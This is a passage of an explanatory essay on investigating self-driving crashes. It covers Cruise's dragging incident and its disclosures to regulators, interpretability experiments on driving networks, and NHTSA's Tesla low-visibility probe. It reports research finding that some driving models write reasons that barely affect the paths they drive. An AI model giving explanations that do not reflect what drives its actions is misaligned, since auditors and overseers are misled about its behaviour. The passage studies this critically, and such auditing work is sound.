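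The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, then started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged her about six metres, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped again because her body was resisting the wheels, and the software classified the mismatch in wheel rotation as a malfunction. Without that error, the car might have driven on for up to 30 metres. One of its cameras had her lower legs in view the whole time.

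Exponent also used the logs to rule out a plausible cause of the dragging, the software's difficulty in recognising the woman as a pedestrian. Cruise's rules for what to do after a collision treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person, so a steady "pedestrian" label would have made no difference. The error that mattered was in her recorded position.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults. The written parts had worked as Cruise designed them, and Koopman concludes that investigators must also look for designs that work as specified but are still inadequate. Management had approved a design that let a car hit someone and drive on without human confirmation. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, could advise a car but did not steer it. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise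 Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for their confirmation.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. Before publishing the technical report, Cruise blacked out long stretches of it, including most of the detail on perception and planning. Stanford CIS (2024) noted these redactions and Exponent's reputation for working with defendants.

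### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted on an internal channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had this information before the company's first meetings with officials that day. A company lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly" in notes for the meeting with NHTSA.

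Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident and wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting the connection kept failing, and by some accounts the presenter paused the video after the impact and forgot to restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Two officials thanked the company, and one set of notes includes the comment "Video worth 1000 words." Cruise sent NHTSA the full file that afternoon.

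California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permit, maintains that Cruise never showed it the second movement. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruptions later that day and immediately asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it.

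Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after such a crash. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the first report, and in the second, a week later, Cruise stated that it had nothing to add. It mentioned the dragging only in the third report, in November. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior members of the team knew that it had moved again.

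Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and criticised executives for focusing on correcting news stories that left out the Nissan. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. It also heard second-hand accounts that people at Cruise were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

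The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software on 950 cars. It said the updated software would have kept the car still after this collision. The state commission that licenses paid rides ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions, and in January 2024 the company offered to pay $75,000. *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (Axios, 2024) reported that the chief executive had resigned, nine executives had lost their jobs and the company had laid off 24% of its staff. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

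The car had recorded the dragging, and the full video was available inside Cruise less than five hours after the crash. The information got no further because of what employees chose to say, show and write down. A regulator that depends on a manufacturer for information cannot easily tell when something is missing. Luu, an engineer who summarised the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been, and that its conduct looks so bad because people expect more of a safety-critical industry. If so, regulators should expect the same problem with other software companies that start running cars.

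In Tempe, the NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's motion against Volvo's own recorders. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's log showed no activity and the streaming companies' records showed that the television programme was playing. But the NTSB had only Uber's data on how the system's classification of the pedestrian changed.

### If one network had been driving

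If an end-to-end network had been driving in Tempe, the NTSB would still have found most of the human failures it identified. It would have had the operator's phone records and evidence that Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking system, cut the number of operators to one and lacked a safety plan. The speed data would have shown that the car slowed only slightly before the crash, for a right turn it had already planned.

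If a single network had turned video into driving commands in the Uber car, investigators would not have had the table of classifications. They would have seen the video and a command that barely changed until it was too late. Extra outputs like Tesla's might have shown whether the network had detected Herzberg, but if it had, they would not have shown why it failed to brake.

The dragging in San Francisco would have been even harder to explain. The network might have mistaken the impact for a bump in the road, learned from recordings of minor collisions that drivers pull over afterwards, or never trained on anything similar. Exponent could rule out the pedestrian label because it had a written rule to check it against, but it would have had no such rule for the network. Cruise could have retrained the network on simulated examples, but it would then have had to test whether the car now also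 stopped dead after harmless knocks.

An end-to-end network might also have avoided one or both crashes. Uber's prediction stage did not use Herzberg's earlier positions because the perception stage had given her a new label, and Cruise's collision detector used a position that the tracking software had got wrong. Both errors arose at the interfaces between modules, which also allowed investigators to find them. An end-to-end network has no such interfaces, and one that took in several seconds of raw video could have used Herzberg's steady movement across the road whatever she looked like.

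If a car driven by such a network hit someone, investigators could learn more only by experimenting on the network. They could edit the bicycle out of the recording, or add a crosswalk under the pedestrian's feet, and see whether the car braked.

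## Experiments that look inside driving networks

For years, researchers have tested driving networks by hiding part of the input, switching off part of the network or rewriting its stated reasons, then checking whether the driving changes. Most of these experiments use recorded drives or simulators. Tests in a moving car are rare, and the most detailed one, by researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, took place on a closed course and a private lot.

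### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example of what such experiments look for. Two networks learn to drive by copying the same human. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings closely, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. Mistaking something that merely accompanies the human's action for its cause is called causal confusion.

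A network can predict a driver's braking with high accuracy by copying the current state of the brake light. Ten minutes of recorded driving at ten decisions a second contains 6,000 decisions. If the driver brakes 20 times, the brakes go on 20 times and off 20 times. A network that repeats the current state of the light is wrong at those 40 moments and right at the other 5,960, or 99.3% of the time. But its errors include every moment at which the driver first reacted to something on the road. Training reduces the average error, so a network that has learned this rule gains little from learning to recognise pedestrians. When the network drives, its own braking controls the light. The light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light stays off.

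As with Hotz's steering network, testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because a human is still operating the brake in those recordings.

The dashboard was a made-up example. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five simple control tasks, including the Atari game Pong. In one version of each task, the network's input also included the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. With this extra information, the Pong network predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than it did without it, but scored worse when it played. Across the tasks, networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of those without it, or never matched it.

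Their evidence from driving came from an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other network. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

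De Haan and colleagues also tried to find out which inputs a network should use. They trained a single network to act with any combination of its inputs switched off, let it play with different combinations, and kept the inputs associated with high scores. They condensed each game frame to 30 numbers, which allows 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. To avoid testing them all, they assumed that each number adds to or subtracts from the score independently. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number, without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

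These experiments explained the problem and produced a fix. But the method needs a short list of inputs that each represent one thing, and it has to let the network act on bad combinations of inputs to identify them. Tesla's network has far more inputs, including the car's own recent speed, which is the kind of history that caused trouble in these experiments.

The problem persists, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later examples, including driving networks that learn to associate a speed reading of zero with staying stopped. Most fixes have worked in one such case, but nobody has shown that they work in others. DAgger is more general but expensive.

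### Heat maps

The easiest way to look for a misleading cue is to make a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the camera image by how much each part matters to the network. If the map highlights the brake light on the dashboard and ignores the pedestrian, the network is probably relying on a misleading cue.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to train a network whose heat maps would be more informative. An image network contains many feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the picture a learned pattern appears. In ordinary training, many of these maps end up highlighting the same places. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn scaled the maps so that they could compare them, and added a term to the training that rewards a high value of

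diversity = sum, over all positions in the image, of the highest value that any map has there

Suppose three equally strong maps each concentrate on a single spot. The sum is 1 if that spot is the same for all three and 3 if each map has a different one. The training therefore pushes the maps toward different spots.

They used the driving simulator CARLA to compare the result with the same network trained without the extra term. In one simulated town, the highlighted area covered 60% of the pedestrians' area in the image, compared with 7% without the term. Across all the types of object they checked there, coverage rose from 9% to 30%. But the share of the highlighted area that fell on those objects stayed at about 2%, which suggests that much of the gain came from highlighting more of the image.

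The new network also completed more of its routes. Its record of infractions per kilometre was mixed:

| Infraction | Validation routes, before | Validation routes, after | Secret test routes, before | Secret test routes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Hit a fixed object | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Ran a red light | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ran a stop sign | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
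| Left the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Red-light infractions fell on both sets of routes. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the worse stop-sign result to speed. The simulator counts a stop when the car slows to two metres per second in a marked area, and the older network drove so hesitantly that it often slowed that much by accident.

They conclude that better interpretability goes with safer driving. The comparison can't establish that, because one change to the training altered both the heat maps and the driving. The more varied features may simply have improved the driving. They also found that the amount of highlighting had correlations of 0.12 and 0.19 with the network's two steering outputs. Squaring these correlations shows that the highlighting accounts for only 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in steering. An auditor who had only the heat map would know very little about where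 the car was going to steer.

A heat map can also mislead someone trying to explain a single decision. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that a network may respond to the lighting, the weather or the layout of the whole scene, none of which sits in one place in the picture. It may also respond to the car's speed, which isn't in the picture at all. In one model they studied, the network's image processing could produce a bright patch in the centre of the map unrelated to the concept under study. Even an accurate map would show only where the network found something useful, so a bright patch on a school bus would not show whether the network was responding to the flashing lights or the yellow paint beside them.

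### CW-Net: named concepts in a real car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), a method that makes the explanation part of the decision process. CW-Net modifies an experimental planner from Motional. The planner is part of a modular system, so it receives a description of the surrounding objects from a separate perception stage. For each of 146 candidate paths, it condenses the path and the scene into a string of numbers *z*, then computes a score *R*(*z*) for how human the path looks. The car follows the path with the highest score.

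CW-Net replaces the last step with two:

*c* = *C*(*z*)

score = *R*′(*c*)

Here *C* turns the string of numbers into ratings for a few named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and *R*′ computes the score from those ratings alone. The team trained *C* on scenes with the right labels and trained *R*′ to pick the path the original planner would have picked. They left the rest of the network unchanged. The new version matched the original about 94% of the time, and its driving results in simulation differed by less than 1%.

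The score depends only on the concepts, so a high rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" does affect what the car does. But on held-out data, only 20% of the scenes that activated this concept had the matching label. The figure was 10% for "close to another vehicle" and zero to two decimal places for the bicycle concept. The planner had never needed to distinguish these situations, and *C* could use only what the planner had learned.

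The researchers then put CW-Net in a real car, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and a screen showing the concept ratings as percentages. They ran it through Lab2Car, software designed to turn an experimental planner's rough path into one that a car can follow safely (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, *Lab2Car*, 2024). Kenny and colleagues report three cases in which the driver misunderstood what the car was doing.

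In one case, the car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high rating for the concept "close to another vehicle", and parked cars were nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, the rating fell and the car started moving again. The team used a variant here in which the concepts run alongside the original planner without affecting its decisions, so the rating was only a clue to why the car had stopped.

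At another spot the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone and drove the same stretch again, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speeds and ratings. This rules out the cone as the cause. The result is consistent with the network responding to a vehicle that wasn't there, but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be to hold that rating at zero and see whether the car drives on. CW-Net also doesn't show what about the empty road resembled a stopped vehicle.

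The cyclist case is the most interesting for safety because the car appeared to work. It stopped for the cyclist every time, yet the bicycle rating stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage the system at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the rider. The car's separate rule-based systems had overruled the planner on each run, so anyone judging it by the car's behaviour would have passed it.

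The road tests produced no statistics on how well the driver could predict the car, so the team showed videos of the three cases to 120 people online. Half saw the CW-Net explanation, and half read that the car had learned from expert human drivers. All of them rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's original, wrong idea. The average was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it. But the participants were judging an explanation of something they had already watched, and the team did not ask them to predict what the car would do next.

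The researchers left a fourth case out of their results. The car braked for no visible reason, and CW-Net again pointed to a stopped vehicle. Further analysis traced the braking to a fault in the part of the planner that generates candidate paths, so the explanation was wrong, though Kenny and colleagues say it arguably led them to the real fault. Online participants who saw the explanation still moved away from the driver's idea by a statistically significant amount. This shift means that the survey measures how persuasive an explanation is, whether or not it is correct.

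CW-Net helped with prediction, at least for cyclists, before anything had gone wrong. This worked only because someone had included cyclists in the list. If horse riders are missing from the list, the driver won't see a low rating for them. For repairs, engineers could use the bicycle rating to decide where to look, but they needed a separate analysis to find the missing input, and the team did not test a corrected planner.

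### Concepts found after training

Motzkus and Bernhard searched two end-to-end research models, GTRS and iPad, for whatever concepts the networks had formed by themselves, without starting from a list of concepts. GTRS is the easier of the two to study because it rates a large set of possible paths and has separate outputs for criteria such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

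Just before those outputs, the network holds a string of numbers *x* for each path. Each number usually mixes several unrelated patterns. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the string as

*x* ≈ *Dz*

where *z* is a new list in which most entries are zero, and each column of *D* is the pattern that one entry stands for. Training makes the squared difference between *x* and *Dz* as small as possible. Their chosen version for GTRS has 256 entries, with at most 64 active at a time. The hope is that each entry then stands for one thing, which a person can name by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

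This worked for some entries. One responded to yellow road markings at left turns, and several responded to a car ahead, at different distances. But Motzkus and Bernhard say that naming every entry is generally not feasible. Replacing *x* with *Dz* also lowered GTRS's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496 out of 1, so the list an auditor reads describes a system that drives slightly worse than the original.

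To see what an entry does, the researchers replaced it with its average value and measured how each output changed. Entries for "car ahead" affected the collision outputs, as they should, and did so much more strongly when the network rated a path that would run into the car in front. But one of these entries, number 58, also affected the output for obeying traffic lights. In the training data, a car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the network had learned to use the car as evidence about the light.

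This is the school-bus problem described earlier, found in an actual model. When a car is the first to reach a red light, a network that relies on the car ahead has to respond to the light without that cue. It is unknown whether GTRS would run the light. It scored 0.999 for obeying traffic lights in the test, so the shortcut did no visible harm there, but the test may contain few scenes where the shortcut would matter.

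A cruder but equally informative check on the driving network iPad was to remove the rear camera's picture, which changed none of the entries. The network did not use the picture, apparently because its training never required it to use the rear view. A tester who knew only which sensors the car carried would assume that the network used the rear camera.

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to repair GTRS by permanently setting three of its entries, numbers 59, 71 and 177, to zero. The overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, also above the untouched model's 0.524. The score for staying on drivable ground rose from 0.75 to 0.88, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 0.92 to 0.97. Progress along the route fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so part of the improvement came from driving more cautiously.

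None of the three entries was the "car ahead" entry that influenced the traffic-light score. The researchers picked 177 because it lowered several outputs at once, and the other two because they tended to accompany it. So the researchers improved the model without showing that they had removed the shortcut they had found.

Still, this kind of repair lets engineers know exactly what they changed, whereas retraining may alter billions of weights. But those three entries may have been useful in situations the engineers don't know about, and the car can get worse at something rare even as its average score rises. All of this work used recorded drives, where other road users do not react to the car, so it can't show how the repaired model would behave in traffic.

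### Reasons in words

Some recent driving models write a sentence about what they are doing before they produce a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason such as "slow down because of the stopped lead vehicle", and then uses all three to generate a path for the next six seconds.

The model learned to write these sentences from about 700,000 video clips labelled by people and AI models. To keep the labellers from using hindsight, Nvidia told them to take causes only from the two seconds before the driver acted, and to use the following six seconds only to identify the decision. This is a sensible precaution against causal confusion in the labels, but each label is still a labeller's judgement of why the driver acted, not the driver's own explanation. The network learns to produce sentences that resemble those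 judgements.

Nvidia found that a model trained only by imitation sometimes named causes that were not in the scene, and sometimes did something other than what it wrote. The company therefore added reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency between the model's written explanation and its driving. A program sorts the planned path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "stop" and compares them with the explanation. The reward is 1 if both the steering and the speed match, and 0 otherwise. Together with a reward for well-argued reasons, this raised consistency by 37%.

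Training on reasons also improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the average gap between the human's path and the best of six predicted paths fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only paths. Nvidia has also driven Alpamayo-R1 on city streets, mainly to show that it can handle them and runs fast enough.

None of this establishes that a particular reason produced a particular action. Learning to write about pedestrians may train a network to detect them, and the network may then brake because it detected one, regardless of what it writes. The consistency reward doesn't rule this out, because it is given whenever the words and the path agree, even if the network derived each separately from the images.

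Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects the path it generates. They changed the words and kept the images the same in four models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They took a sentence the model had written, such as one about moving left around a truck, reversed its meaning, and had the model generate a new path. Any change of wording can slightly alter a network's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

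In Alpamayo-1.5, the newer version, reversing the decision shifted the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras shifted it by 3.28 metres, so the words have some effect, about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and Orion, deleting the text or replacing it with dots generally mattered more than changing what it said. Orion's path moved no more when its sentence recommended the opposite action than when the researchers rephrased it.

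Manalu and colleagues also left the sentences unchanged and checked whether the car's path matched them. When Alpamayo-1.5's output described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), no better than a coin toss. That model had been trained with reinforcement learning. A version of the older Alpamayo-R1 without that training matched in 59 of 121 scenes (49%).

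These figures may slightly understate how well Alpamayo did. The test measures only where the path ends, and a car that edges left around a parked van then returns to its lane can finish on either side, depending on how the road bends. AutoVLA did far better, with 187 out of 202 on one set of scenes, but its left and right paths typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests many were proper turns.

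AutoVLA's words and actions nearly always agreed, yet on the same set of scenes, reversing its stated decision had only about 8% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This suggests that AutoVLA mostly doesn't act on the reasons it gives, although an inspector who compared its sentences with its paths would have concluded that it does.

In a further test, the researchers erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The model's new explanation no longer mentioned the object, so the explanation does depend on the images. However, the path did not always change with the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from moving right to moving left but drove almost the same path as before.

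*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested the understanding of 13 models with 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car in recorded street scenes, and what would change if, for instance, a light turned red. Guessing would get 45.8% right. The best model got 70.6%. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9%, although some of its errors may be due to formatting, because the test counted unreadable answers as wrong. Across the 13 models, how well a model answered had almost no relation to how well it predicted the human driver's path (a correlation of −0.1).

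They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons for a single scene, and its path did not change. This seems stronger than the result from Manalu and colleagues, but it comes from only one scene, and an average shift of 0.64 metres could include many scenes in which the words make no difference.

A written reason could still help an auditor detect a fault. If it mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, something has gone wrong in the network, whether or not the car reacts. A correct reason is much weaker evidence that a fault has been fixed. After retraining, a model may generate the correct reason for stopping behind a school bus and still drive on, so engineers have to test the car's path separately.

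Tesla's system is harder to assess because the company has not released its driving networks. Nvidia has released Alpamayo for anyone to run, so researchers with no connection to the company could rewrite its sentences and erase trucks from its input. Elluswamy's remark that only the control commands matter on the road suggests that Tesla's plain-English explanations are produced alongside the driving decision and not used to make it, as in the parallel version of CW-Net. If a Tesla hit someone and the log contained a sensible reason for what the car did, investigators would need Tesla's help to rerun the scene with that reason changed.

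## Tesla in glare, fog and dust: a car that may not know it cannot see

NHTSA has depended on this kind of help from Tesla since 17 October 2024, when it opened an investigation into crashes of cars running FSD in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency suspects that this camera-only system, which a driver must supervise, does not detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and so does not warn the driver in time.

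### Nine crashes

The investigation began with four crashes that NHTSA learned of through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. In one, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla hit and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

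Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash. The day after reporting it, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. It later concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. An update could affect a crash without preventing it, for example by warning the driver half a second earlier, and Tesla did not claim that it might have affected the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

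The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in the company's data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also examining why many of Tesla's crash reports arrived months late, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

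On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and widened it from about 2.4 million cars to about 3.2 million. The larger figure is an estimate of how many cars have FSD, not how many have shown the fault. The agency also began examining six more recent incidents. If it finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel will consider whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*). An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

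In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed questions, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. As of early December, no answers appear to be public, and Tesla does not appear to have recalled any cars over this fault.

### A component that watches the cameras

Until 2021, Teslas had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. When Tesla began moving to cameras alone that year, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which has to determine whether the cameras can still see well enough to drive by. If they can't, FSD has to warn the driver, and it may also have to slow down or hand over control. NHTSA is concerned with conditions that the car can't clear for itself, such as a dust cloud, rather than ordinary rain or darkness, which wipers and headlights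 can deal with.

In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA names two versions of the component, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the training data and decision threshold of each, which suggests that both are trained networks. If so, Tesla is using one learned component to check whether conditions allow another to work. openpilot's steering limit is a number that a person can read, but nobody can write a similar rule for how a picture looks when it is too foggy to drive.

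The component also has to assess the cameras mostly from their own images. A radar would let the software compare two sensors that fail in different ways. If the radar detected something 80 metres ahead and the cameras showed an empty lane, at least one of them would be wrong, and the car could slow down or warn the driver.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a public post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. This is a reasonable worry about ordinary radar, because a car that brakes whenever its radar and cameras disagree will sometimes brake unnecessarily. But Musk told the editor of Electrek in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and that no such radar existed. The editor replied that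 it did, and Musk did not answer that point.

Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants the emails, tests and reports behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects what cameras miss. The document's title suggests this, but the document is not public, and Electrek acknowledges that it doesn't know the contents. NHTSA says only that the document seems relevant to changes in the detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras.

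Tesla has since announced a camera improvement it calls direct photon counting. It told investors in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests. Even if the claim is right, making better use of the light that reaches a camera can't recover light that dust or fog has blocked.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A driving network's confidence doesn't always fall when the picture gets worse, so software can't always detect a bad picture by monitoring confidence. The arithmetic of a small made-up network shows why.

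Suppose the network decides whether the lane ahead is clear or blocked. It computes a score *a* for "clear" and a score *b* for "blocked", and a standard formula converts the two scores into a probability:

confidence in "clear" = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Suppose *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 on an empty road in good light. The difference is 4, so the network's confidence that the lane is clear is 98.2%.

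Now suppose a stationary lorry is in the lane, behind thick dust. During training, the network learned to raise *b* when it detected tail lights, a dark shadow under a vehicle or the straight edges of a trailer. The dust hides all three, so *b* stays at −1. The picture also looks less like an ordinary empty road, so *a* might fall slightly, say to 2.5. The difference between *a* and *b* is now 3.5, which gives 97.1% confidence that the lane is clear.

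The formula only compares the two answers. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, and there is no option for "can't tell". The formula also doesn't measure how closely the picture resembles the training examples. If most training pictures without a visible vehicle showed an empty lane, the network has learned to classify a lane as empty when no vehicle is visible.

An unusual picture can even raise the network's confidence. The last step in many networks is a weighted sum, so doubling every number that enters it doubles both scores (ignoring any fixed constants). In the clear-weather example, the difference between the scores would grow from 4 to 8 and the confidence from 98.2% to 99.97%, even though doubling the numbers adds no information about the road.

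Developers can check a network's confidence figures by testing whether it is right 97% of the time when its confidence is 97%. But they have to run that test on recorded scenes, and a good result is weak evidence that the figures will be accurate in scenes of a different kind. An end-to-end network may not produce a confidence figure at all. Its command to hold a steady 100 kilometres an hour looks the same whether it has seen an empty road or could not see anything.

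One remedy is to train a detector on pictures people have labelled as foggy, dusty or full of glare, as Tesla apparently did. Such a detector can work well on the conditions in its training set but may miss others, such as condensation between a camera's lens and its outer cover. Electrek says Tesla's software sometimes fails to detect this condensation.

Developers can also train several networks from different starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning, or measure how far a network's internal values for a new picture are from its values for the training pictures. Neither method needs examples of every hazard. But several networks trained on the same clips can all make the same mistake, and a detector of unfamiliar pictures will also flag harmless ones, such as a van painted like a zebra.

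### Fewer nuisance warnings, more missed ones

Such a detector usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and the car warns the driver when the score passes a threshold that developers choose. As an invented example, suppose Tesla tests a detector on 100,000 separate minutes of driving, and the cameras cannot see well enough in 1,000 of them.

| Illustrative result | Warn above 0.5 | Warn above 0.8 |
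|---|---|---|
| Hits: poor vision, warning given | 900 | 700 |
| Misses: poor vision, no warning | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms: good vision, warning given | 1,980 | 198 |
| Good vision, no warning | 97,020 | 98,802 |

At the lower threshold, the driver gets a false alarm about every 50 minutes, and more than two in three warnings are false. Many drivers would learn to ignore the warnings. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts false alarms by 90%, to about one every eight hours. Nearly four in five warnings are then genuine. But misses triple, because the 200 minutes of poor vision that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 no longer trigger a warning.

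This would not show up in overall accuracy. The share of minutes that the detector gets right rises from 97.9% to 99.5%, because good vision is so much more common than poor vision. A detector that never gave a warning would score 99%. A company could therefore truthfully report that an update had improved accuracy and removed nine out of ten nuisance warnings, even though the updated detector missed three times as many dangerous minutes.

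Changing the threshold always trades one kind of error for the other, while better training data or a better network can reduce both. To tell which kind of change a company has made, an auditor needs all four counts from before and after it. NHTSA asks Tesla for these counts for every update since April 2023 made to reduce false detections in poor visibility, or the needless braking they cause, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed.

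In the table, every warning also counts as equally useful. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. That change would not affect the detector's hits and misses, but a driver looking out of the side window could miss a silent yellow message. A warning that appears half a second before impact also counts as a hit unless the tester sets a time limit. The letter therefore includes questions about how long the system takes to recognise each condition, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passed between the last alert and each crash.

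### An audit by letter

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the sizes of the datasets used to train, validate and test both versions of the detector, and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each dataset. It also asks for the error counts and the threshold, with the dates and reasons for any changes. Tesla must also supply ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe.

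Finding very few examples of dust in the training data would give a likely reason for missed dust clouds without anyone having to interpret a weight, much as comma.ai found the cause of its steering drift in its training labels. A large number would prove less, because ten thousand pictures of glare might all come from a few motorways on sunny evenings and include no low winter sun reflected off a wet road.

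Error counts have the same limit. If Tesla tested the detector on 300 independent dusty scenes and it missed none, the company could be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 1% of such scenes. But that figure applies only to scenes like those in the test. Tesla couldn't use it to predict how the detector would respond to wildfire smoke if the test included none.

The ten examples are a fairly weak check on labelling. NHTSA would probably notice if half the labels were wrong, but if one in ten were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no wrong labels about 35% of the time.

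The agency's request for logs and video may be more useful for explaining the crashes. The agency asks which software each car was running, what alerts the driver received, what path the car planned and what the screen would have shown. If the logs include the detector's score, investigators could use it to distinguish two faults. A score of 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8 would mean that the detector had nearly recognised the problem and that the threshold Tesla's engineers chose had prevented a warning. A score of 0.05 would mean that the detector had missed the problem, and investigators would have to examine the training data or experiment on the network to find out why.

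NHTSA also asks Tesla for its current definition, and any earlier ones, of "regressions", a term Tesla often uses in internal documents as a measure of performance. If Tesla had narrowed the definition, the count of regressions could have fallen without any change in the software. Even with a fixed definition, the count would cover only the situations that Tesla tests.

The question about the red colour and the chime is probably the easiest for Tesla to answer fully. People decided to change the alert, and they may have left emails, studies or meeting notes explaining why. An investigator can judge that decision, like Uber's one-second braking delay, without understanding any neural network.

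In its request, NHTSA asks how many miles Teslas drove each month in each driving mode, but not how many of those miles were in fog, glare or dust. Without that figure, nobody can compare the crash rate of FSD in fog with that of human drivers in fog. The agency also asks Tesla for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update, and to answer that properly Tesla would need some measure of how much its cars drive in these conditions.

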